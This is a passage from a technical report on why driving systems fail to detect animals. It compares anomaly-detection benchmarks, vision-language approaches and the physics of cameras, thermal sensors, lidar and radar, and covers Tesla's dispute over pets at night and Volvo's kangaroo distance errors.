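| Image resynthesis | No | 51% | 27% |
| SynBoost (resynthesis plus uncertainty) | Yes | 55% | 66% |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 92% | 7% |

The best method found animals far more reliably than unusual vehicles, for which its average precision was 79%. But pixel scores give more weight to large, close animals, and anomalies cover almost 14% of all pixels in this dataset. The results are worse when connected regions are counted instead. Across all 100 images, maximized entropy missed 85 of 262 anomalous regions, even though a 25% overlap was enough to count as a detection, and it marked 413 false regions, or about four per image.

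These methods were also slow. On a workstation graphics card, maximized entropy took 1.07 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 90 km/h to travel 27 metres. One of the distance-based methods took over a minute. Newer hardware would shorten these times considerably.

#### StreetHazards

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) introduced StreetHazards, a dataset of simulated street scenes. Its creators placed 3D models of unusual objects inside the simulator instead of pasting pictures onto photographs. The simulator lights these objects like everything else in the scene, so a network can't identify them by mismatched light or rough edges. According to *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021), the dataset has 5,125 training images, 1,031 validation images without anomalies and 1,500 test images, each group from different simulated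 towns. The test anomalies come from a set of 250 objects, but it is unclear how many of these are animals.

Genilotti and colleagues criticise StreetHazards because some of its objects are unrealistic or in places that don't matter for driving. They criticise RoadAnomaly21 because every image contains an anomaly, so it can't show how often a method raises an alarm on an ordinary, empty road.

#### The AD4AD comparison

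Genilotti and colleagues used a different simulated dataset, *AnoVox* (Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues, 2024), which contains 178 anomalous objects. Of these, 33 are animals. The others include 53 household items and 67 oddities such as statues and Pokémon figures.

The eight methods in the comparison came mostly from factory inspection, where they detect scratches and dents. They train only on normal images. PatchCore, for example, stores the features of many small patches from normal scenes and flags any new patch whose features are far from all the stored ones. Dinomaly trains a network to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and flags the places where the reconstruction fails.

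Most methods could detect whether a frame contained an anomaly, but many couldn't locate it. The best version of PatchCore classified frames with an F1 score of 0.97, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect, but its average precision for marking the anomalous pixels was only 0.09. Dinomaly scored 0.94 and 0.66 on the same two measures. A small version of Dinomaly did almost as well and took 19 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary Intel processor. A car at 90 km/h travels about half a metre in that time. One version of another method, PaDiM, took 24 seconds per frame.

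So speed no longer rules out this kind of detection, but the accuracy figures should be treated with caution. Genilotti and colleagues set each threshold to the value that gave the best F1 score on the test images, which makes every method look more accurate. Their 1,850 frames came from ten road scenes, and they don't say how many of the anomalies were animals. The simulator normally places one anomalous object in a scene, so if the ten scenes followed that pattern and drew evenly from the collection, about two of the objects would be animals.

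### Occupancy prediction

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled, instead of detecting objects. Bogdoll and colleagues used a grid measuring 100 by 100 by 64 metres, which contains 5.12 million voxels, each half a metre wide. A deer standing across the lane would fill roughly nine of them. The planner can treat the lane as blocked if anything fills the space above it, without classifying the obstacle.

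With lidar, a voxel that returns pulses is filled, and the voxels those pulses crossed are free. A camera-only system needs a network to estimate which voxels are filled and which are free from images, but developers can train it on lidar recordings without anyone labelling objects by class. The method's clearest advantage over a detector with a class list is that a dog on the pavement is a filled space like any other, and nothing in the training teaches the network to ignore it.

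The camera-only version still depends on appearance. A network that was never trained on a grey deer against grey pavement may fail to detect that the deer rises above the road surface. Bogdoll and colleagues used their grid to score anomaly detectors, not occupancy prediction, so their results don't show how well occupancy prediction works for animals.

### Open-vocabulary and vision-language models

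An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever a user describes in words, rather than for a fixed list of classes. Researchers train one network on images and another on text, using huge numbers of captioned pictures, until an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. The detector then compares the numbers for each image region with those for a phrase such as "deer" or "animal on the road" and reports the region if they are similar enough. A user can add wildebeest by typing the word, without retraining the detector.

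*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) used such a detector to search nuScenes recordings for rare events. It set a very low confidence threshold of 0.15, accepting false detections such as reflections and billboards, and then used larger vision-language models to check the results. These models answer questions about images in text, and could reject, for example, a "person" that was only a poster. The whole system found 96.6% of the events, compared with 47.5% for a simpler search by image-text similarity. It runs on stored recordings, so the check can be slow, and it could help developers find the animals already in their data. But the detector still searched for a list of words that someone had written, such as "orange drum" and "debris".

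Prompted models also do poorly when asked where a car can drive. Zhang and colleagues gave six of them descriptions of areas that a car can or can't enter. The best of the six marked 69% of the anomalous pixels in RoadAnomaly21 as undrivable, and the worst marked 1.4%.

#### VOLA

Zhang and colleagues propose a model, VOLA, that gives each pixel two ranks instead of naming objects. The first rates how suitable the spot is for driving, on a seven-step scale. The second rates how bad a collision there would be, on a five-step scale. Light obstacles are near the bottom of this scale, cars rank above buildings, and people, cyclists and animals share the top rank. A planner could use these ranks directly, whereas it could not tell a deer from a mattress if both were labelled "unknown".

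VOLA uses internal features from layer 19 of 32 in Qwen3.5, an existing vision-language model. Each feature summarises a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a smaller network sharpens this coarse map to full resolution. The large model runs once per image and skips text generation, the slowest step in such models. The training data were 3,752 frames from a driving simulator.

On RoadAnomaly21, VOLA gave the top rank to 77.5% of the pixels that should have received it. People count as a known class in that dataset, so this was in effect a test on animals. Four ordinary segmentation networks with the same training scored between 20% and 70%. On StreetHazards, VOLA scored 55% and the best of the other networks scored 48%. Mask2Former, one of the strongest networks on familiar street scenes, was among the worst on both datasets.

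All five models marked at least 97.8% of the anomalous pixels as undrivable, a less prominent result that may matter more for braking. Even a standard network apparently rarely mistakes a large unfamiliar animal for open road if it learns where a car can drive. However, the figure counts only pixels on anomalies, so it doesn't include false alarms on empty road.

#### The semantic observer

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model as a supervisor that runs alongside the normal driving software. The model takes five frames, captured one second apart, and outputs one word, "Normal" or "Anomaly". An "Anomaly" output would hand control to a fail-safe system.

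On a top-end graphics card, the model took about 25 seconds per frame before optimisation and about half a second afterwards. On video clips from a British hazard-perception test, it detected 51 of 66 hazards, a recall of 77%. It also raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal cases, which reduced its precision to 38%. Compressing the model further, to 4-bit numbers (NF4), saved almost no time and cut recall to 11%. Runwal and colleagues set safety targets of 90% recall and 80% precision. They report that the system meets the precision target, but they measured that precision on still images of damaged roads, using the NF4 version, which they rule out for video. They give no separate result for animals.

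They consider a half-second delay acceptable because the hazards they have in mind develop over seconds, but a deer leaping from the verge gives less warning than that. At 90 km/h the car covers 12 metres while the model computes its answer. In the experiment a new set of frames began only every two seconds, which could add another 50 metres.

### What counts as unknown

Much of the best performance on unknown animals comes from models trained on images of animals. Maximized entropy used outlier images from COCO, excluding any that contained a Cityscapes class. COCO labels ten kinds of animal, none of them in Cityscapes, so the outliers almost certainly included cows, sheep and horses. The network had no "cow" class but still learned to treat cow-like objects as outside its known classes. Without outlier data, no method exceeded 51% average precision on animals.

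VOLA depends on Qwen3.5, which was trained on vast numbers of captioned images. The networks it was compared with were first trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with hundreds of animal categories. The factory-inspection methods also used networks trained on large photo collections. In each case, the animals were absent only from the last stage of training.

Bogdoll and colleagues applied a stricter rule, counting an object as an anomaly only if it is absent from both the driving data and the class list. They point out that dogs often appear unlabeled in training images, so an anomaly detector may treat a dog as normal. They trained two methods, one for cameras and one for lidar, entirely on simulated scenes without anomalies. Both failed on most of the test objects. In a scene with a cow on the road, the camera method marked only parts of the cow's outline. The lidar method's uncertainty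 was no higher for the cow than for the ground, and it mostly classified the cow as a car.

These scores look worse than they would in an ordinary image test because Bogdoll and colleagues counted voxels, and only a tiny fraction of voxels contain an anomaly. Still, the lidar method's designers intended it to train with unknown objects present, and without them it produced no useful uncertainty estimates. Open-set methods therefore reduce the need to label every species, but they still need varied pictures of animals.

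### False alarms

A car that reacts to anything unfamiliar will also react to things that don't matter. Chan and colleagues made a second dataset of 327 photographs with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on different road surfaces. They found that cracks and leaves could trigger false alarms, and that a gravel or wet surface could itself look like an anomaly. The maximized entropy method had an F1 score of 89% on gravel but only 31% on wet road that reflected the sun. Lidar can also cause false alarms, because on a cold day steam and exhaust can reflect its pulses and look solid.

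Some alarms are correct but still unhelpful. A plastic bag drifting across a motorway is an unknown object, and a benchmark counts its detection as correct, but braking hard for it could be as risky as braking hard for the foam cooler in Mitra's example. If the detector can't distinguish a bag from a hare, the planner has to treat them the same way, either stopping for both or for neither.

Supporters of open-set detection can answer that the car doesn't have to make an emergency stop for every alarm. It could slow down gently first, then brake harder if the object persists over several frames or a second sensor confirms it. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row. This would filter out brief errors, such as a flash of reflected light, but it would delay the car's response. It also wouldn't filter out false alarms from a wet patch of road, which looks strange in every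 frame.

VOLA's ranks offer another answer, since a bag should rank low and a hare high. However, VOLA doesn't rank light obstacles reliably in real photographs. It correctly ranked 79% of their pixels in StreetHazards' simulated scenes, but only 38% in RoadAnomaly21's photographs.

### Small animals

Software often suppresses false alarms by discarding anything small. Chan and colleagues dropped every marked region smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and smaller than 50 in their obstacle photographs. With the maximized entropy method, this cut false regions in the obstacle photographs from 758 to 158, while the number of missed obstacles stayed at 177 of 388.

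The right minimum box size depends on the camera and the distance. In an image from a camera that is 2,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a dog 80 centimetres long and half a metre tall, 50 metres ahead, fits a box of about 28 by 17 pixels, or about 480 pixels in area. A 500-pixel minimum would filter out the dog until the car was almost within its 45-metre stopping distance from 90 km/h. A deer at the same distance fills more than five times that area, so it would easily pass.

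Lidar software has a similar filter. Before looking for objects, it usually estimates the road surface and removes the points close to it, because otherwise it would detect the road as an obstacle. The height cutoff has to allow for bumps and slopes. If it is 20 centimetres, the software removes every point on a hedgehog and most of the points on a cat.

Voxels can also hide small animals. Bogdoll and colleagues give each voxel the label of the point nearest its centre, so a voxel that contains a small animal can be labeled as road. They tried smaller voxels and found no significant effect on their results, but both of their methods performed so badly that a finer grid could do little to improve them.

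Detection methods can also miss small objects before any filter is applied. Genilotti and colleagues found that even their most accurate method for marking pixels tended to miss tiny or distant objects. Chan and colleagues tested their methods on another dataset of small obstacles, with dim and blurry images, and the best method missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 obstacles.

One reply is that small animals rarely endanger the people in the car, and that swerving for a squirrel may be worse than hitting it. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect passengers. But a car designed this way would not try to avoid most of the animals that die on roads, so a general obstacle detector would protect them little better than a class list would.

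### Obstacles without behaviour

A system that cannot classify an object also cannot use its class to predict how it will move. Suppose a deer stands three metres from the lane, and a car travelling at 90 km/h is 60 metres, or 2.4 seconds, away. A general obstacle detector reports something solid, motionless and outside the car's path. The same description fits mailboxes, bushes and signposts, and a car that slowed for all of them would rarely reach normal speed on a country road. A driver who recognises the deer slows down because it may jump into the road.

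A tracker can measure an unknown object's speed as well as a known object's, so a cow walking steadily into the lane is less of a problem than a deer that hasn't moved yet. VOLA's top rank would indicate to the planner that a collision with the deer would be serious, but not that the deer may enter the road. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet connected the ranks to a planner.

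A single broad "animal" class would fill part of this gap. It would let the planner slow the vehicle near any animal beside the road, before the animal enters the lane, without a separate model for each species. A general obstacle detector, which works only once something is in the way, could still catch whatever the class missed in the lane. The broad class would again need labeled animals to train on, but it could recognize an unfamiliar antelope if the antelope looked more like an animal than like a bush.

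## The view that the sensors receive too little signal from animals

Class lists, anomaly scores and obstacle detectors all depend on what the sensors record. A cat on a dark street, or a deer far ahead on a country road, may produce too weak a signal for any software to distinguish the animal from its surroundings. If that is why cars miss animals, developers need better sensors more than they need more labels.

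### Size at braking distance

A signal is useful only if it arrives while the car can still stop. The stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. As an illustration, assume a delay of half a second and hard braking on dry asphalt, at 7 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car needs about 7 + 14 = 21 metres. From 100 km/h, it needs about 14 + 55 = 69 metres.

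An object's height in the image, in pixels, is

h = f × H / d

where H is its real height, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera that is 2,000 pixels wide and covers about 53 degrees has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The table shows how tall an animal or a person appears to that camera at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision.

| Object | Real height | Image height at 21 m (50 km/h) | Image height at 69 m (100 km/h) |
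|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.25 m | 24 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Deer, to the shoulder | 1 m | 95 pixels | 29 pixels |
| Adult | 1.7 m | 162 pixels | 49 pixels |

At seven pixels tall, the cat shows up as a blob, and its legs and tail can hardly be made out. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it, to save time. If the software reduces this image from 2,000 pixels across to 640, the cat at 69 metres is about 2 pixels tall and the deer about 9. The camera recorded more detail of the cat, but the software discarded most of it. A failure that looks like weak signal may therefore come from limited computing power.

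Distance also mattered in the cassowary trial in Queensland, where the last detector's success rate fell by more than half beyond 100 metres, even though the cameras and network were the same. Distant birds may also have been rarer in the training images, so their smaller size in the image may not explain the whole drop.

Small size in the image is a good explanation for missed cats on fast roads but not for missed deer in town. At city speed, even the cat has 24 pixels, which should be plenty in good light. In unfamiliar scenes, Singh and colleagues' detectors also missed many animals that annotators had found in the same pictures.

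### Darkness and coat colour

A camera is a passive sensor. It depends on the light an object reflects and on how much the object stands out from its background (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

On an unlit road, that light comes from the headlights. At twice the distance, the beam spreads over four times the area, so the animal's fur looks a quarter as bright. The animal also covers a quarter as many pixels, so the total light the camera collects from it falls with the fourth power of the distance. A cat at 69 metres is about one eleventh as bright in each pixel as a cat at 21 metres, and the camera collects less than a hundredth as much light from it.

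Brightness alone doesn't make an animal visible. What matters for a camera is contrast:

C = (R₁ − R₂) / R₂

where R₁ is the share of light that the coat reflects and R₂ is the share that the road reflects. A grey coat that reflects 11% of the light, on asphalt that reflects 10%, has a contrast of 0.1. A black coat that reflects 4%, on pale concrete that reflects 25%, has a contrast of −0.84, so the black cat is far easier to pick out as a silhouette. Stronger headlights brighten the animal and the road equally and leave the contrast unchanged.

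They do reduce the noise. Light arrives as photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N. Suppose that a pixel on the road collects 100 photons and a pixel on the grey cat collects 110. The difference of 10 is no bigger than the usual random variation, so one pixel is useless. Combining pixels helps:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ C × √(n × N)

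where n is the number of pixels on the animal. At 69 metres, a cat that is 7 pixels tall and 12 long covers 84 pixels, and the ratio is about 9. A ratio of 5 is usually enough to rule out chance.

So even this poor image holds enough light to reveal the cat, provided that the road is uniformly bright. Real asphalt has patches, oil stains and tar seams that may differ in brightness from their surroundings by much more than 10%. Averaging over pixels or frames reduces the random variation in the photons but doesn't remove a tar seam. The software still has to distinguish a cat's outline from a seam's, so the problem is again one of training.

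A longer exposure would also collect more light, but it would blur moving animals. A cat crossing the road at 5 metres per second travels 17 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. At a distance of 69 metres, this blurs its image by about 5 pixels, when the whole cat is only 12 pixels long. Cats, dogs and deer are somewhat easier to detect, but only when they face the car, because a reflective layer behind their retinas sends headlight beams back as two bright points.

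### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras don't need headlights because they detect the heat that objects emit, which grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Fur at 15°C therefore emits about 7% more heat than ground at 10°C (288⁴ / 283⁴ = 1.07). Thermal cameras pick up this difference easily, so on a cold night a grey kitten on grey tarmac appears in the image as a bright shape on a dark background.

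Warm backgrounds remove this advantage. In summer sun, asphalt can be hotter than an animal's coat, so the animal looks dark instead of bright. As the road cools in the evening, it reaches the same temperature as the coat, and for a while the contrast almost vanishes. A thick winter coat also hides an animal, because it keeps heat in and its outer hairs may be only slightly warmer than the air.

An aftermarket car camera sold by the American company FLIR shows some of these limits. Its manual warned that the detection of pedestrians and animals "may work poorly or not at all during the daytime", according to *Use of Vehicle-Mounted Heat Detection Systems to Reduce Animal-Vehicle Collisions* (2016), a review for California's transportation department. The camera had a resolution of 320 by 240 pixels and a 24-degree field of view. A deer 69 metres away would be 11 pixels tall in its image,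 and a cat would be 3.

A narrow field of view makes distant animals larger in the image, but it cuts off the verge close to the car. With a 24-degree view, a deer 10 metres to the side leaves the picture once the car is within 47 metres of it. According to a 2013 University of Minnesota report quoted by Caltrans, the in-car systems of the time detected large animals straight ahead but not those at the roadside. Ordinary glass also blocks far-infrared light, so a thermal camera can't sit behind the windscreen. FLIR's usually went behind the front grille, with a heated window to prevent icing.

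### Autoliv's night-vision system

Carmakers have sold a thermal animal detector since 2013. Autoliv, a Swedish maker of car-safety equipment, developed the idea with FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency, in a project registered with Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. Vinnova's *Night Vision Animal Detection for Active Safety* reports that the two concentrated on deer, roe deer, moose and related species because the deer family is involved in more than 90% of animal accidents in Sweden and Germany.

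To get training data cheaply, the engineers built animated 3D models of animals with realistic heat patterns and simulated what a far-infrared sensor would record in different weather. To check the simulated heat, they filmed real animals in deer parks and zoos with a calibrated sensor. They also drove at night on roads where wild animals often appear. Someone in the car started recording by hand after spotting an animal, so this method probably favoured animals that were easy to notice.

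The prototype, installed in a car, detected animals well, but its false detection rate was "somewhat too high". The simulated images helped most with situations that are hard to film, but they couldn't replace real recordings because the simulated animals lacked some of the poses and movements of real ones.

*Night vision animal detection* (Forslund and Bjärkefur, 2014) presents the finished product, which Audi, BMW and Daimler used. The product used cascade boosting. Boosting combines many weak tests, such as whether one patch is warmer than the patch below it, into a stronger one. A cascade runs groups of these tests in sequence and drops a region of the image as soon as it fails one group, so the processor spends little time on empty forest. If each of ten groups keeps 99% of the animals and 30% of the background regions it receives, the whole cascade keeps about 90% of the animals and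 six in a million background regions.

Autoliv developed the detector with thousands of hours of thermal video from around the world, including several hundred thousand images of animals in traffic. A tracker followed each animal's movement, and a further check removed false detections. Forslund and Bjärkefur report that the system detected animals up to 200 metres away with very few false warnings. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in about seven seconds. The system warned the driver, and in some cars it also lit up the animal with a separate lamp.

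The 200-metre figure probably applies to large animals. With the resolution of FLIR's camera, a deer at that distance would be about 4 pixels tall and a 2-metre-tall moose about 8. Autoliv's camera may have been sharper, but a cat would still have been tiny in the image.

Autoliv's system is good evidence that heat can provide a usable signal where headlights don't. It is weaker evidence that sensors were the main obstacle, because Autoliv also collected more animal images than Singh and colleagues did for their colour-camera experiments. The product alone doesn't show how much of its performance came from the thermal camera and how much from the data.

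### Few independent tests

The performance figures come from Autoliv itself. In 2016, Caltrans looked for outside evaluations of thermal animal detectors for cars and found no rigorous ones. Two organisations that specialise in animal collisions, including the Western Transportation Institute at Montana State University, knew of none either. The review also found no research on how drivers respond to the systems' animal warnings, and it suggested that Caltrans test a system on the road.

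Nearly a decade later, Kämä and Peltonen, two researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland, still had little to compare their own work with. They report in *Saving Christmas* that Autoliv gave no accuracy figures beyond an accepted error rate of one false detection per year, and claimed to detect "almost all relevant animals" without listing them. That rate is far lower than the cassowary sign's one a day, but a system can achieve it by reporting almost nothing, so the figure means little without recall.

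Kämä and Peltonen wanted a cheaper way to prevent Finland's roughly 4,000 collisions with reindeer each year. They attached a small FLIR thermal camera to an Android phone and took 408 pictures of reindeer at Ranua Zoo on one cloudy October day. They added public thermal images of deer and people, then trained 27 neural networks, nearly all of them convolutional, to classify pictures as deer or human.

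Three network designs were each trained on public images for five different lengths of time, then tested on a set that included reindeer pictures from the study itself. Accuracy varied widely with design and training time, from 49% to 99.8%. Guessing would score 50%, since half the pictures showed people. When the training and test sets were swapped, the best accuracy fell to 88%, and five of the 15 versions labeled every picture as human.

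The test is also easier than detection on a road. Each picture showed either a deer or a person, so the network never had to tell a landscape with an animal from an empty one. The pictures of deer and people came from different collections, taken with different cameras, so a network could partly succeed by recognising the style of the picture. Kämä and Peltonen conclude that thermal imaging is as accurate as ordinary cameras for identifying reindeer, but they compare their scores with those of studies that used other animals and other tasks, rather than photographing the same reindeer with both kinds of camera.

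Kämä and Peltonen's camera would also have difficulty detecting reindeer at braking distance. Its thermal sensor has 80 by 60 pixels and covers 50 degrees, so a reindeer 1.1 metres tall would fill about 4.5 pixels at 21 metres and less than 1.5 pixels at 69 metres. They plan to test the method in a vehicle, which would require a camera mounted outside the car and reindeer available for the test.

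### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't depend on street lamps or headlights. It also doesn't need contrast between an animal and the road. A kitten's fur and the asphalt may reflect the same share of a laser pulse, but pulses that hit the kitten return sooner because they travel a shorter distance. Lambert writes that lidar works the same at midnight as at noon. If anything, it works slightly better at midnight, because sunlight adds noise.

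A small body returns few pulses, though. Suppose a lidar sends pulses 0.1 degrees apart, both horizontally and vertically. At 69 metres, neighbouring pulses are 12 centimetres apart, so a cat 25 centimetres tall and 40 centimetres long returns about seven of them. At 21 metres, the same cat returns about 75. A deer at 69 metres returns around 50 if its body and legs fill half of a rectangle 1 metre tall and 1.4 metres long.

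Seven points could come from a cat, a clump of grass or a bump in the road. Removing the road surface by discarding every point below 20 centimetres would leave even less to detect, only the top 5 centimetres of the cat. With rows of pulses 12 centimetres apart, more than half of all scans would put no point there.

A dark coat shortens the range further. As long as the animal fills the laser beam, the strength of the return is proportional to the share of light the coat reflects, and falls with the square of the distance. A lidar that can just detect a surface reflecting 40% of the light at 200 metres can detect one reflecting 10% at 100 metres, and one reflecting 5% at 71 metres, which is barely more than the stopping distance from 100 km/h. A black cat is therefore harder for a lidar to detect than a grey one, although a grey cat on grey asphalt is harder for a camera. But most automotive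 lidars use near-infrared light, and fur that looks black to people may reflect more near-infrared than visible light.

### Radar

Radar also works in the dark, and according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*, it can continue working in fog, glare and dust. However, animals return a weak echo. The strength of a radar echo is proportional to σ / d⁴, where d is the distance to the object and σ is its radar cross-section, a measure of how much it reflects. The greatest distance at which a radar can detect an object therefore grows with the fourth root of σ. This means detection range shrinks much more slowly than cross-section, but a cat's cross-section is so small that its range is still short. If a car has a cross-section of 10 square metres and a cat one of 0.01, a radar that detects the car at 200 metres detects the cat at about 36, which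 would be enough in a city but not on a fast road.

Radar can also fail to separate an animal from its surroundings. At a distance of 69 metres, a radar with a resolution of 1.5 degrees cannot separate objects less than about 1.8 metres apart side by side, so the echo of a small animal merges with that of a nearby kerb or drain cover. Radars usually distinguish moving objects from still ones by their speed along the line of sight. An animal crossing straight in front of the car has almost no speed of its own along that line, so its echo looks much like that of the road.

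These lidar and radar figures are calculated from geometry and assumed values, and measurements on real animals could differ a good deal. They suggest that both sensors should register a deer at any normal driving speed and a cat at city speeds, but that either could miss a cat at 100 km/h.

### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla's choice of sensors became the subject of a public dispute over pets in October 2026. Its robotaxis rely on cameras alone. The company dropped radar in 2021 and has never shipped a car with lidar, as Popa (2026) notes in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. On 3 October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the service in Austin, Texas, would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He wrote that the main problem Tesla was trying to solve was how to avoid running over pets at night: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac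 in the dark."

Lambert called this the textbook weakness of cameras and said lidar and radar were the answer. Musk has long argued the opposite. He called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In October he replied to a user that visible-light cameras work very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count", as Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Presumably he means that Tesla's network uses the camera's raw brightness values rather than images processed for human eyes. That processing can erase small differences in dark areas.

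The noise calculation above gives this argument some support, because 84 faint pixels together can reveal a cat that no single pixel reveals. But the argument may fail where the road has patches and seams, because counting photons doesn't remove them from the image. Musk seems aware of this, since in a later interview he described the challenge as gray kittens on gray tarmac "with tar seams at night in low visibility", according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a reprint of a *Daily Mail* report. Tesla's manuals reportedly warn that poor lighting can degrade what its cameras capture.

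By 12 October, Musk was calling his rival Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoting a software update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). He claimed that Tesla had solved the problem, but Ghanamma notes that he gave no date for the update and no data on how well it works.

Musk's claim to have fixed the problem in software counts against the view that the sensors are at fault, although his post on 3 October sounds like support for it. A software update doesn't change the cameras, so if the update works, the old images must have contained enough signal to detect the kittens, and Tesla's earlier software failed to use it.

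The service's opening hours prove little either way. It launched in June 2025 with rides until midnight, and Tesla later cut this to 10 p.m. *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that the sun was setting in Austin just after 7 p.m., so the streets were as dark at 10 as at 11. *Tesla Cybercabs take over Austin’s F1 weekend* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that Tesla moved the closing time to midnight on 17 October and to 1 a.m. for a Formula 1 weekend, and that it plans to run around the clock before the end of the year. This suggests Tesla is growing more confident, but outsiders can't check whether that confidence is justified. *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (OKdiario, 2026) notes that the company hasn't published how many pets its cars have met at night or how often they braked for one.

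A federal investigation into Tesla's driving software doesn't supply the missing evidence. The agency's letter, as OKdiario describes it, concerns glare, fog and airborne dust in cars with a human driver and doesn't mention pets, although Potter writes that the investigation overlaps directly with the problem of detecting them. A footnote describes darkness as a condition that headlights can address.

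Waymo's latest system combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. Its roughly 4,000 driverless cars operate at all hours. Dmitri Dolgov, its co-chief executive, argues that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early" as developers add data and training. He is talking about driving in general, and Waymo has released no comparison for small animals at night. Its cars have run over pets despite having lidar and radar, although a collision doesn't prove that the sensors missed the animal.

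Musk's other objection to extra sensors is "sensor contention", which means that the software must decide which sensor to trust when they disagree. Suppose that at some distance the cameras miss 30% of cats, the lidar misses 20%, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a cat, it misses only 6%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it has few false alarms but misses 44%. In practice, the misses won't be fully independent, because a distant cat is hard for both sensors to detect. A second sensor can therefore make detection worse if developers combine the two badly, but this justifies leaving lidar out only if nobody can combine them well.

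Cost has become a weaker reason to leave lidar out. The carmaker Rivian puts the price at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according to Potter. Legislators may also settle the choice before the evidence is conclusive. A bill in New Jersey would require two kinds of sensor in addition to cameras.

### A comparison that would settle it

Neither company has published data that compares the two approaches on a grey cat at night. A fair comparison would record the same encounters with colour cameras, a thermal camera, lidar and radar mounted on one car. Researchers could use life-size animal models with real fur and heated bodies, in several sizes and coat colours, and test them on dry and wet asphalt by day and by night. They would then train one detector per sensor on the same labelled encounters and set the thresholds so that each detector raises the same number of false alarms per 1,000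 kilometres of ordinary road.

A useful test would measure, for each sensor, how far away the animal is when the detector has reported it in, say, 95% of approaches. If the cameras detect a grey cat at 15 metres and the lidar detects it at 40, a car travelling at 50 km/h can reliably stop for it with lidar but not with cameras alone. Detectors that combine two or more sensors should go through the same test, since contention between the sensors would shorten the detection distance or increase false alarms.

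The researchers would also have to distinguish weak signal from poor training. They could retrain the camera detector on increasing numbers of night images of animals. If its detection distance keeps growing, the cameras recorded enough signal and the detector lacked examples. If the distance levels off well short of the lidar's, and people who study the brightened raw images can't find the cat either, the cameras probably recorded too little signal.

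Testing whether complete cars stop for animal dummies would not be enough to show whether the sensors receive too little signal, because a car can detect a cat in time, report it correctly and still brake too late.

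## The view that animals are seen but their distance, motion or importance is misjudged

After a car detects an animal, its software still has to work out how far away the animal is, where it is going and whether it justifies an emergency stop. An error in any of these can delay braking as much as a missed detection. The best-known example is Volvo's trouble with kangaroos.

### Volvo's kangaroos

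In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, Volvo safety engineer Martin Magnusson called kangaroos one of his team's hardest challenges. Pedestrians "keep on the surface", he said, but image-processing software has to allow for an animal that jumps. A Volvo director had earlier told GoAuto (2013), in February of that year, that the company's planned animal detection would only need calibrating to recognise kangaroos.

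In 2015, Volvo sent a team to film kangaroos at Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra. The company announced that it would develop a system using radar and a camera to brake for kangaroos at highway speeds. Its earlier research had covered moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger, slower and less erratic than kangaroos.

The Swedish research led to a product called Large Animal Detection, which was due in showrooms in 2016 with the S90 saloon. According to a factsheet from Volvo Cars, it could detect large animals that stood on the road or moved slowly across it, side-on to the car. The owner's manual, Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, says that the system can't detect all large animals, and lists those that run, face the car or are partly hidden. Detection also depends on the animal having "a normal pattern of movement". A kangaroo hopping across a road is outside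 these limits, yet a Volvo spokesman said in Schmitz's *Man or Moose?* (2016) that the Australian version was for kangaroos.

In 2017, David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that when a kangaroo is in the air, "it actually looks like it's further away," and that it looks closer again once it lands. Just Auto attributes this to the software's use of the road surface as a reference point. Gilboy explains in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* that the software judged an animal's distance by where it seemed to be standing. Moose stay level with the road, so the Swedish tests didn't reveal the weakness.

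Volvo said it expected to find a technical solution, but it appears never to have released one for kangaroos. In August 2026, its online manual, *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, still gave elk and horses as examples of large animals and listed running animals among those the system may not detect.

### How a jump changes the distance

A single camera measures angles, not distances. To estimate an object's distance, software can assume that the road is flat and that the object touches it. If the camera is at height h and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road at distance Z appears

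y = f × h / Z

pixels below the horizon. The software measures y and calculates the distance as f × h / y.

Now suppose that the animal's feet are at height j above the road. They are only h − j below the camera, so they appear y = f × (h − j) / Z pixels below the horizon. The software still uses the full height h and gets

Z' = f × h / y = Z × h / (h − j)

The textbook formula for estimating distance from where an animal's feet appear in a camera image assumes the feet are on the ground. With a camera 1.4 metres high, a kangaroo 30 metres away whose feet are 0.7 metres off the ground would be placed at 60 metres. Volvo hasn't published its code, which may have worked differently.

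This can also happen when the animal's feet are on the ground. Long grass can hide a deer's legs, and the software may then mistake the lowest visible part of the body for the feet. The table shows the estimated distance for an animal that is actually 30 metres away.

| Lowest visible point above the road | Possible cause | Distance reading |
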